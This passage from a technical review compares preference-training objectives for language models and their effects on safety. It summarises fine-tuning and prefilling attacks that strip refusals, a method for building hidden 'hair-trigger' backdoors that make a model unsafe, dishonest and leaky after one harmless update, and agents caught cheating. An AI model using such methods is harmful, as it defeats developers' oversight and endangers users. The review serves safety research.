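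The same thing can happen even with the right flip rate if each pair has only one label. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss minus a third of the margin, so widening the margin always lowers it. Correct and flipped labels cancel out only across many similar pairs. A model that memorises individual pairs could therefore widen every margin indefinitely, including those of mislabelled pairs. Under cDPO, each margin would stop growing at about 1.39.

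Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate ε as known in their theory and choose it by cross-validation in practice. For simplified policies, they prove that flips multiply the bound on the estimation error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.67 at a 20% flip rate and 5 at 40%. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, offsetting the flips would take about 2.8 times as much data at 20% and 25 times as much at 40%. In experiments on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO got worse at high noise levels, and rDPO held up better than DPO or cDPO.

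### Noise that varies from pair to pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on difficult pairs than on easy ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore uses a separate probability for each pair that its label was flipped. At 50%, the pair gets no weight. Above 50%, training can reverse the label and favour the response marked as worse. This can correct mislabelled pairs, but if the estimate counts reasonable disagreement as error, it can also train the model against those raters' preferences.

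Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add an adjustable noise term $\xi_i$ to each pair's margin and charge a penalty for using it. Leaving out their length term, the loss for one pair is

$$\min_{\xi_i \ge 0}\; -\log\sigma(m_i + \xi_i) + \lambda\,\xi_i$$

For $\lambda$ below 1, this caps the pair's weight in the gradient at $\lambda$. A pair with a margin of −4, where the policy strongly disagrees with the label, has a weight of 0.98 under DPO but 0.5 with a cap of $\lambda = 0.5$.

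Developers don't need to know the flip rate, but the method assumes that bad labels are rare and look like outliers. If most annotators make the same mistake, the policy will learn it, and the few correct labels will look like outliers. The full method also penalises length and adds an SFT-like term to limit overoptimisation, so developers have three strengths to set.

### Training for the worst dataset nearby

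Labels can be correct and still come from the wrong mix of prompts or people. Distributionally robust optimisation deals with this by minimising the worst average loss over all datasets within a set distance of the real one:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{P:\, D(P \,\|\, P_0)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the training data, $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed. If $D$ is the KL divergence, the worst dataset weights each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ corresponds to a larger distance. With three examples, the weights are:

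| Example | Loss | Ordinary weight | Weight at $\tau = 1$ | Weight at $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Hard | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

The average loss rises from 0.73 to 1.06 and then 1.31, so training concentrates on the hard example. This helps if users will ask more questions of that kind, but does harm if the example is hard because its label is wrong. In that case, the cap on weights described above would be the better choice. A developer has to decide which is more likely.

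The KL version can only reweight examples already in the data, so a kind of prompt that never appears there keeps a weight of zero, however large the allowed distance. The Wasserstein version also allows the examples themselves to change slightly, and developers can approximate it by penalising losses that change quickly when the example does.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply the idea to an online method called REBEL. The current policy $\pi_t$ generates two responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the loss is

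$$\ell = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

If the rewards are 1 and 0 and $\eta = 0.5$, the loss is zero when the first response's log-probability has risen by 0.5 more than the second's. The robust versions minimise the worst-case squared error over data distributions close to the training distribution, measuring closeness by the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance or the chi-squared divergence.

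The test on new objectives used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mixtures of two scores from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates 19 qualities. The model was then evaluated on five scores, three of which, including honesty and coherence, had not been used in training. DPO and REBEL did noticeably worse on the unseen objectives. Robust versions of DPO recovered some of the drop, and robust versions of REBEL did better still. All the scores came from the same reward model, so the shift was fairly mild, and the test used only 128 prompts.

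Results for a larger change of domain are harder to interpret. Sahu and Wells trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of prompts and tested it on preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. They counted a win when training had raised the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and they did not evaluate any text that the models wrote. DPO won on 72.9% of pairs, REBEL on 75.0% and the chi-squared version of REBEL on 78.0%.

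### Breaking the link between score and style

A reward model can learn to favour irrelevant features even when the labels are correct. If 80% of the preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones, a model that always picks the longer response will be right 80% of the time. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such correlations by adding new comparisons to the training data.

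Robust reward model (RRM) training adds preference pairs in which one or both responses come from other prompts. If only one response is off-topic, the on-topic response always wins. If both are, the pair counts as a tie. Suppose people preferred a tax answer in bold type to a plain one. In an added pair, the plain tax answer would beat a cooking answer in bold. Across the added pairs, bold type does not predict the winner. Each original pair yields 14 new ones, but the researchers kept only those that an ordinary reward model predicted badly.

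RRM raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose most on difficult chat questions but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to label data for DPO. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with RRM, which also made its answers about 29% shorter. ODIN, an earlier method that removes only the effect of length, reached 48.3%. A developer who already knows that length is the problem can therefore get most of the gain on this test with ODIN, but RRM doesn't require the developer to identify the cue.

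The added pairs can't rule out every shortcut. A reward model could first check which response is on topic and, if both are, choose the one in bold. That rule would fit the tax example and all the pairs added to it. This may be why RRM only partly resisted the bias in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, where better answers mentioned "AI". The method also assumes that the cue doesn't depend on the prompt, but agreement with a user's opinion does, because the same response under another prompt is off topic.

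Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to reward attention to the prompt directly. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from a response. Each prompt comes with four responses by different writers or models, so that differences in style tend to average out. The reconstruction error $s$ then enters the reward-model loss:

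$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

If the preferred response has the lower error, the added term is negative, and the reward model needs a larger gap between its scores to reach the same loss. If the preferred response has the higher error, a smaller gap is enough.

The decoder distinguished preferred responses from longer or more flattering rewrites 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at telling them from rejected responses, so it can supplement human labels but not replace them. The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench was 83.2% with ordinary training, 85.9% with RRM and 86.8% with the new loss. For the 2-billion-parameter model, RRM did better than the new loss, with 75.5% accuracy compared with 74.5%.

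The method assumes that a good response follows the intent of the prompt, which is false for harmful requests. A refusal may reveal far less about what the user asked than a dangerous answer does. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the extra term when the preferred response's error is much higher than the rejected response's, which affected about 7% of the training pairs. Safety accuracy still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one.

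### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* that part of the fragility comes from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Small disturbances do more damage when the weights sit at a sharper minimum. Suppose two minima both have a loss of 0.10, but the first has a curvature of 2 and the second, which is sharper, has a curvature of 40. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 raises the loss to 0.11 from the first minimum and to 0.30 from the second.

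Their method, ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimisation), minimises the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ShaPO}}(\theta) = \max_{\|\epsilon_S\| \le \rho}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \epsilon_S)$$

The change $\epsilon_S$ affects only weights related to safety. To find them, ShaPO trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate safe from unsafe responses, then selects the 1% of neurons that align best with the classifier. During training, it moves these weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. It does this on every fifth step, which roughly doubled training time for the larger models.

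The models were trained on one safety dataset and tested on four others. The table gives average attack success rates according to two automated judges. Dr.DPO is another distributionally robust version of DPO, designed for noisy labels.

| Training | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 46.3% | 23.0% |
| DPO | 41.2% | 22.9% | 14.4% |
| IPO | 42.6% | 20.4% | 14.0% |
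| cDPO | 41.9% | 30.7% | 21.3% |
| rDPO | 39.7% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Dr.DPO | 23.9% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| ShaPO on token probabilities | 7.7% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| ShaPO with a reward model | 6.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Controlling sharpness explains only a small part of ShaPO's lead over DPO. Adding it to plain DPO on Llama 3 8B lowered the rate from 28.8% to 26.3%, according to one judge. The reward-model version in the table builds on Dr.DPO, which reached 3.7% by itself on the same measure. Adding the reward model lowered this to 2.3%, and adding ShaPO lowered it to 1.3%.

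The large gap between rDPO and cDPO is also suspicious, since the researchers flipped no labels in this experiment. rDPO's gradient is nearly three times as strong as cDPO's at a margin of zero and an assumed flip rate of 20%, and all methods used the same learning rate. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how strongly each loss pushes the model towards refusing. The comparison doesn't include harmless requests, so over-refusal could account for some of the low rates.

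In a separate test, Yang and colleagues flipped labels, and the reward-model version did best even when 40% of them were wrong. But its reward model had learned from uncorrupted labels in the same family of data, and a developer with a noisy dataset may not have such labels. ShaPO also depends on whether the classifier found the right weights. If a new kind of harm depends on other weights, the loss gives them no special protection.

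### Refusals that rest on the first few tokens

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested how much such openings reduce harmful responses. They wrote the start of the response for base models. The opening "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2-7B base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma 7B base model.

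A model can therefore appear safe if training changes little more than the first few words of its answers. Qi and colleagues found signs of this in harmful answers, where the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse after a harmful opening. People who write target responses for SFT don't start with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In RL, a policy that always opens with a refusal hardly ever generates a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for how it would continue one.

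As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to more than 50%. They think the same weakness helps explain attacks that search for a string that makes the model begin with "Sure, here is", and attacks that sample many responses until one starts without a refusal.

To counter these attacks, they added training examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, which often made the model more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) obtained effects deeper into the response by presenting DPO's training pairs in stages. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe responses rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models also better resisted attacks that supplied the opening of a response. But making one unsafe response less likely doesn't guarantee that the model will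 refuse instead.

Models may still be able to recognise harm later in a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses. The model's internal activity at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text, more clearly the further the response had gone.

Further training can also weaken a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples with the ordinary SFT loss. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions for the first tokens changed most, because the safety-trained model had given the first tokens of the harmful answers such low probabilities that their losses and gradients were much larger than those of later tokens.

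Qi and colleagues therefore propose a token-by-token fine-tuning loss. It still trains the model to give the new responses, but limits how far the probabilities of the first few tokens can move from those of the safety-trained model. They report that this makes refusals more persistent under fine-tuning attacks.

The loss is designed for damage that begins in the opening tokens, so it protects less against training that keeps a polite opening and changes what follows. It also works only if the fine-tuning uses it. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can ensure this, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use ordinary SFT.

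## The same task under different objectives: controlled comparisons

The papers that introduced most of the losses above, including Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning loss, also compared them with older ones. Researchers tend to tune a loss they propose more carefully than its rivals. A fairer test is to train copies of one model on the same task, changing only the objective.

Controlled comparisons of training objectives are hard because different losses need different data. A researcher comparing SFT with DPO has to give DPO rejected responses that SFT never uses. Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison either, since a learning rate or a value of $\beta$ that suits one loss can work badly for another.

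### Rankings that change with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) put 51 algorithms into one codebase and used it to train Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of several sizes on school maths problems from GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers. SGRPO is a version of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

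| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – |

SimPO ranked last among the methods in the table at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion. At the larger size, it gained 10.0 points over the untrained model, compared with 0.6 for SFT.

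Li trained the smaller models in full but the 7B model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. To see whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained a 3B model both ways. SimPO scored 6.9% each time, and the differences for SFT and DPO were small. LoRA is therefore an unlikely cause, though Li lacked the hardware to train the 7B model in full.

Answer format explains much more. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% when the scorer required a particular format and 62.9% when it accepted the right number in other formats. At 7B, the lenient scorer lowered SimPO's result by 4.9 points and raised SFT's by 3.9. This cut SimPO's lead over SFT from 9.4 points to about 0.6, so most of the lead came from how the models formatted their answers.

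SimPO's poor results on small models may also reflect its settings. Li lists a single $\beta$ of 0.1, with SimPO's required margin $\gamma$ at 0.5. If SimPO used that $\beta$, the chosen response's average log-probability per token would have to exceed the rejected one's by 5 to reach the margin, compared with 0.25 at $\beta = 2$. A $\beta$ of 0.1 has a quite different effect in DPO, which sums log-probabilities over the whole response.

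Li then trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes the score by about 1 point. But ORPO averaged 53.9%, against 49.8% for DPO, and even that difference was not significant after correction. With five runs per variant, the test can miss a 4-point improvement, so it doesn't show that the variants are equivalent.

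The differences between methods also mostly disappeared on other benchmarks. At 1.5B parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a set of harder problems, and 0.47 points apart on average across three general reasoning benchmarks. Li did not test refusals or honesty.

### Jailbreaks after training on harmless data

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied safety instead. They fine-tuned models on maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six methods, then measured how often five kinds of jailbreak succeeded. Four of the methods were SFT, DPO, ORPO and SFT with a KL penalty. The other two were inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, and conditional fine-tuning, which adds a control label such as "safe". Both keep the SFT loss and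 change the prompts, so they differ from plain SFT in data rather than objective.

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the methods were about equally vulnerable after 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens but diverged sharply after 200,000 to 400,000, when SFT and DPO were the most vulnerable. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the maths problems. With inoculation prompting, the attack success rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

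Their averages over all attacks and training lengths show a different pattern. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, ORPO had the lowest attack success rate at 6.8%, but SFT was second at 8.5% and the KL penalty had the highest at 11.5%. Including the short runs should shrink a gap that opens late in training, but not reverse it. On legal questions, all six methods fell between 11.8% and 12.3%, a spread well within the margins of error.

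The comparison also gave DPO and ORPO unsafe responses as rejected examples, so those two methods received some safety training that SFT did not. The published formula for the KL method subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward the model for moving away from its starting point. This is probably a misprint, but it makes the method's high rate harder to interpret.

### Refusals with and without reasons

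In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests. They used plain SFT, SFT on responses that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
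| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| SFT with reasons | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| SFT with reasons | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| SFT with reasons | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
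| ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons, though its lead on StrongREJECT for Qwen was within the margin of error. It also over-refused less than plain SFT on every model.

The training data differed substantially between methods, although Nguyen and colleagues say they held it fixed. Both SFT versions used 16,000 ordinary prompts from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 safety prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO needed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the researchers matched the safety prompts to the original BeaverTails data and obtained 11,179 training examples. ORPO training therefore used nearly three times as many safety examples, each with a rejected response, and apparently no ordinary instructions. Either difference could have lowered the ORPO model's attack success rate, regardless of the loss function.

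The data mix may also have reduced capability. On 200 general knowledge questions, where guessing would score about 25%, the Llama model scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO. But the data mix doesn't easily explain ORPO's lower over-refusal, because training only on safety data would normally be expected to make a model more cautious. Perhaps many of the preferred BeaverTails responses were safe answers rather than refusals.

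The comparison between the two SFT versions is cleaner because they share a loss and a set of prompts and differ only in their target text, as in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. Adding reasons cut attack success on StrongREJECT by 23 to 28 points for Llama and Gemma, but made much less difference on WildJailbreak. It also reduced over-refusal on all three models. But Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they could have missed some that the models worded differently after reasoning.

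### What changed inside the models

To examine how each model produces a refusal, Nguyen and colleagues then averaged its internal activity separately over 256 harmful prompts and 256 harmless ones. Subtracting one average from the other gives a "refusal direction" for each layer. On all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasons.

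They interpret this as evidence that the training method, and not just the data, reshapes refusal. However, plain SFT and ORPO, which differ in both loss and data mix, ended up more alike than the two SFT versions, which share a loss and differ only in the reasoning text. This suggests that the content of the responses affected the refusal direction more than the loss did.

To find the components that cause refusals, the researchers replaced a component's activity on a harmful prompt with its activity on a harmless one and measured how the output changed. In Llama, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasons and −0.15 after ORPO. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over many components, while SFT with reasons concentrated more of it in a few.

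They also tried to correct the models without retraining, by adding the refusal direction to the models' activations during inference. In the Gemma model trained with reasons, this cut attack success by up to 18.8 points. Steering the Gemma ORPO model away from refusal lowered its over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%. But strong steering reduced the Llama models' general-knowledge scores to between 0% and 4%.

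Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method produced refusals that were at once spread over many components, separate from general ability and easy to correct with small edits. They tested one run per condition and did not test online RL. Results varied somewhat even between repeated tests of a single Gemma model, with responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changing from refusal to compliance.

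### Why another study ranked ORPO last

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about ORPO. They started from one SFT version of LLaMA-7B and trained it further with PPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO on a mixture of general and safety data. On safety prompts from other datasets, DPO and PPO did best, and ORPO's safety score dropped sharply to the lowest of the four.

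Both results can be true, because Nguyen and colleagues compared ORPO only with versions of SFT, while Janiak and colleagues compared it with other preference methods. ORPO could be safer than SFT but less safe than DPO, which would fit Janiak and colleagues' view that ORPO inherits some of SFT's weaknesses.

The starting points also differed. ORPO's SFT term is meant to replace a separate SFT stage, so a model that has already been through SFT may benefit less from it. Janiak and colleagues also used an older model, and their safety score combined harmful compliance, over-refusal and a broader judgement of harmlessness. A method that lowers attack success but causes too many refusals could do well on the first measure in Nguyen and colleagues' table but poorly on this combined score.

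### Restricting the objective and the data separately

A comparison with fixed settings can favour whichever loss those settings suit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) avoided this by having AI agents search for the best method under each restriction. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier work, proposed training methods and saw one another's results. Each method could use one GPU for about 30 minutes. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data.

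For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that training closes:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. They worked on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 attempts in which monitoring found cheating.

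For sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with restrictions on the objective and the data.

| Allowed objective | Allowed data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Public datasets, used word for word | 6.0% |
| SFT | Anything, including the model's own answers | 4.5% |
| SFT plus KL self-distillation | Anything, including the model's own answers | 18.7% |
| Any | Anything, including the model's own answers | 26.4% |

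KL self-distillation trains a model to bring its probabilities closer to those of a frozen copy of itself, called the teacher. As in consistency training, the teacher's prompt can contain only the plain question while the prompt for the model being trained also includes the user's opinion. Adding only KL self-distillation closed about two thirds of the gap between SFT with free data and the unrestricted search. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective mattered more than the data.

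They also argue that SFT cannot express what the KL term does, but this claim is too strong for at least one version of the KL term. Suppose the teacher answers "No" 60% of the time and "Yes" 40%. SFT on a single sampled answer pushes the model towards that answer alone, while the KL term pushes it towards the 60/40 split. Over many samples, however, SFT approaches the same split, because its expected loss on the teacher's samples equals $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. In a 30-minute run, the KL term may have an advantage mainly because each example gives the model all of the teacher's probabilities.

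In 74% of the methods from the unrestricted search, the agents changed a model's internal activity directly, typically to push the teacher away from sycophancy before the student learned from it. The winning method did this, so the last step, from 18.7% to 26.4%, depended largely on better training targets, which counts in this report as a change in the source of the labels.

The geometric mean makes the contrasts look larger because one weak benchmark pulls down the whole score. The best method using SFT and free data closed 37.0% of the gap on a test of feedback to users but only 1.1% on a test of social sycophancy. The unrestricted method closed 67.7% and 33.3%. Across these two benchmarks, the unrestricted method's geometric mean is more than seven times as high, but its ordinary average is less than three times as high.

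The ablation covers one failure in one 2-billion-parameter model, with one search per condition, and Chen and colleagues did not run the held-out benchmark for it. Chance could account for some of the differences. In other sycophancy searches, where the researchers removed some of the agents' tools, the best results ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%, a wider gap than the 7.7 points between the last two rows of the table. They report that results varied more between repeats of a condition than between conditions.

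The result may not generalise, because changing the data alone can be quite effective when the starting model is much more capable. In another of their experiments, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents could change only the data. With about 2,400 examples, the best version scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

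### Success on a single benchmark

The agents' methods generalised only when the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues scored the agents on one prompt-injection benchmark, where a model must ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On a second prompt-injection benchmark, the same method made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%, and on a third it closed only 2.0%.

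They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of agents each optimised for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. On refusal benchmarks that a team had not optimised for, its winning method changed the model's score by an average of 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

The StrongREJECT benchmark also rewarded over-refusal. Methods that failed a separate over-refusal check closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed.

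All these jailbreak benchmarks consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, so the lack of transfer between them is more surprising than the lack of transfer from maths to common-sense reasoning in Li's study. It also means that rankings of SFT, DPO and ORPO based on one or two benchmarks may not hold on others.

### Which losses break and restore safety

Further training can remove refusals as well as add them. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) took four safety-trained models, trained them to answer harmful requests, and then tried to make them safe again. For the attack, they took 390 harmful questions from earlier work, used language models to generate an unsafe and a safe response to each, and checked the responses by hand. SFT trained the models on the unsafe responses, while DPO and ORPO trained them to prefer the unsafe responses to the safe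 ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to 1,900 new questions. All methods except full SFT used LoRA.

| Model | Before | SFT with LoRA | Full SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 41.5 | 75.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.1 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 59.6 | 77.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 24.8 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 42.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 8.9 | 51.3 | 22.6 | 79.6 |

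Zhang and colleagues conclude that ORPO is the most effective way to break safety. ORPO has the highest average across the four models, 75.4%, but it leads only when Gemma is included. On the other three models, it averages 74.1%, below SFT with LoRA (75.7%) and full SFT (77.7%).

SFT with LoRA used a learning rate nearly seven times as high as DPO and ORPO did, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the loss. The type of adapter (the small set of added weights that training changes) also made a large difference. With the same loss, SFT produced 36.0% unsafe responses on average using the IA3 adapter and 59.0% using LoRA.

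DPO and ORPO used the same pairs, adapter type and learning rate, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of the losses. DPO barely changed Llama's behaviour, raising unsafe responses from 35.1% to 41.5%. The failed attempts to teach Manacá-1B to refuse had a similar result in the opposite direction. In both cases, the model learned from pairs without becoming much more likely to produce the preferred kind of response by itself. ORPO's SFT term directly trains the model to produce that response.

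The researchers found signs of this in Gemma by checking which words its intermediate layers favoured when asked about choking someone. Before the attack, the later layers favoured "apologize" and "sorry". After DPO they favoured words such as "not" and "sure", and after ORPO, words describing the harmful act.

To restore the safety of Llama and Gemma models, Zhang and colleagues trained them on 950 pairs from an existing safety dataset. DPO generally worked best, except on models made unsafe by SFT with LoRA or its memory-saving version, QLoRA. But it reduced Llama's general ability more than other methods did. The researchers think SFT and ORPO taught the models to copy superficial patterns in the safe responses, while DPO taught them what made one response safer than the other.

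The quality of the preferred responses may also have mattered. Each preferred response is safer than the rejected one but not necessarily safe, and an SFT term still trains the model to reproduce it. This could explain why SFT with LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO made Gemma less safe in cases where the original attack had hardly affected it.

Repairing a model after an attack did not return it to its earlier state, even when the repair used the attack's own pairs with the labels swapped. Over five rounds of attack and repair on Llama with ORPO, each attack produced somewhat fewer unsafe responses than the previous one, while each repair left somewhat more. General ability also declined modestly.

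### Models that behave alike until the next update

Zhang and colleagues trained the models further and observed how they responded. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that nobody can determine such a response from a model's answers alone, even with unlimited questions, because two models can answer every prompt identically and still react differently to the same update.

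A network with two weights illustrates why. It computes $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. Model A has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$, while model B has $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 10$. Both always output their input. Now take one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1 to bring the output for $x = 1$ closer to zero, using half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight:

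| Model | Output before | New $w_1$ | New $w_2$ | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 1 | −0.9 | 9.99 | −8.99 |

Model A moves slightly towards the target, while model B goes far past it. The general proof multiplies one layer by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next by $A^{-1}$. The matrices cancel when the model runs but not in its gradients. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose $A$ so that one training step on harmless data makes the model produce a forbidden output. The number of outputs that someone can hide in a model this way grows with its number of spare parameters.

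To build such models in practice, they used a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = L(\theta; D_{\text{good}}) + L\big(\theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_{\text{update}});\; D_{\text{bad}}\big)$$

The first part trains the model to behave well now. The second takes an imaginary step on harmless data and trains the model to behave badly after it. The harmless data were 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca. The researchers applied the method to jailbreaks, honesty and private information, then made one real update with data from Alpaca, Dolly (another instruction dataset) or GSM8K. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

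| Version | Update | Safe responses, AdvBench | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Original | Alpaca | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile | None | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile | Alpaca | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Fragile | Dolly | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Fragile | GSM8K | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

Before the update, the fragile version looked nearly as safe as the original. One step on Alpaca data removed most of its refusals, made it answer dishonestly and exposed facts it was supposed to have forgotten. A step on maths data had little effect, and the method failed when the researchers used a step size ten times smaller.

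Bakman and colleagues built these models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces similar ones. The proof also covers only tests of a model's answers. A developer with access to the weights can fine-tune a copy and test it again, although no one can try every possible update. Equal attack success rates after training therefore don't establish that two objectives make models equally robust to later fine-tuning. Of the studies compared here, only those by Zhang and colleagues and by Bakman and colleagues measured this robustness by training the models again.

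| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Also differed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Loss and model size | Model family, maths problems, optimiser | Source of the responses; LoRA only at 7B | Maths and general reasoning |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Six training methods and amount of data | Tasks, LoRA, optimiser | Unsafe rejected responses for DPO and ORPO; altered prompts for two methods | Task skill, jailbreaks, personality tests |
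| Nguyen and colleagues | SFT, SFT with reasons, ORPO | Base models and most settings | Data mix for ORPO | Jailbreaks, over-refusal, internal activity |
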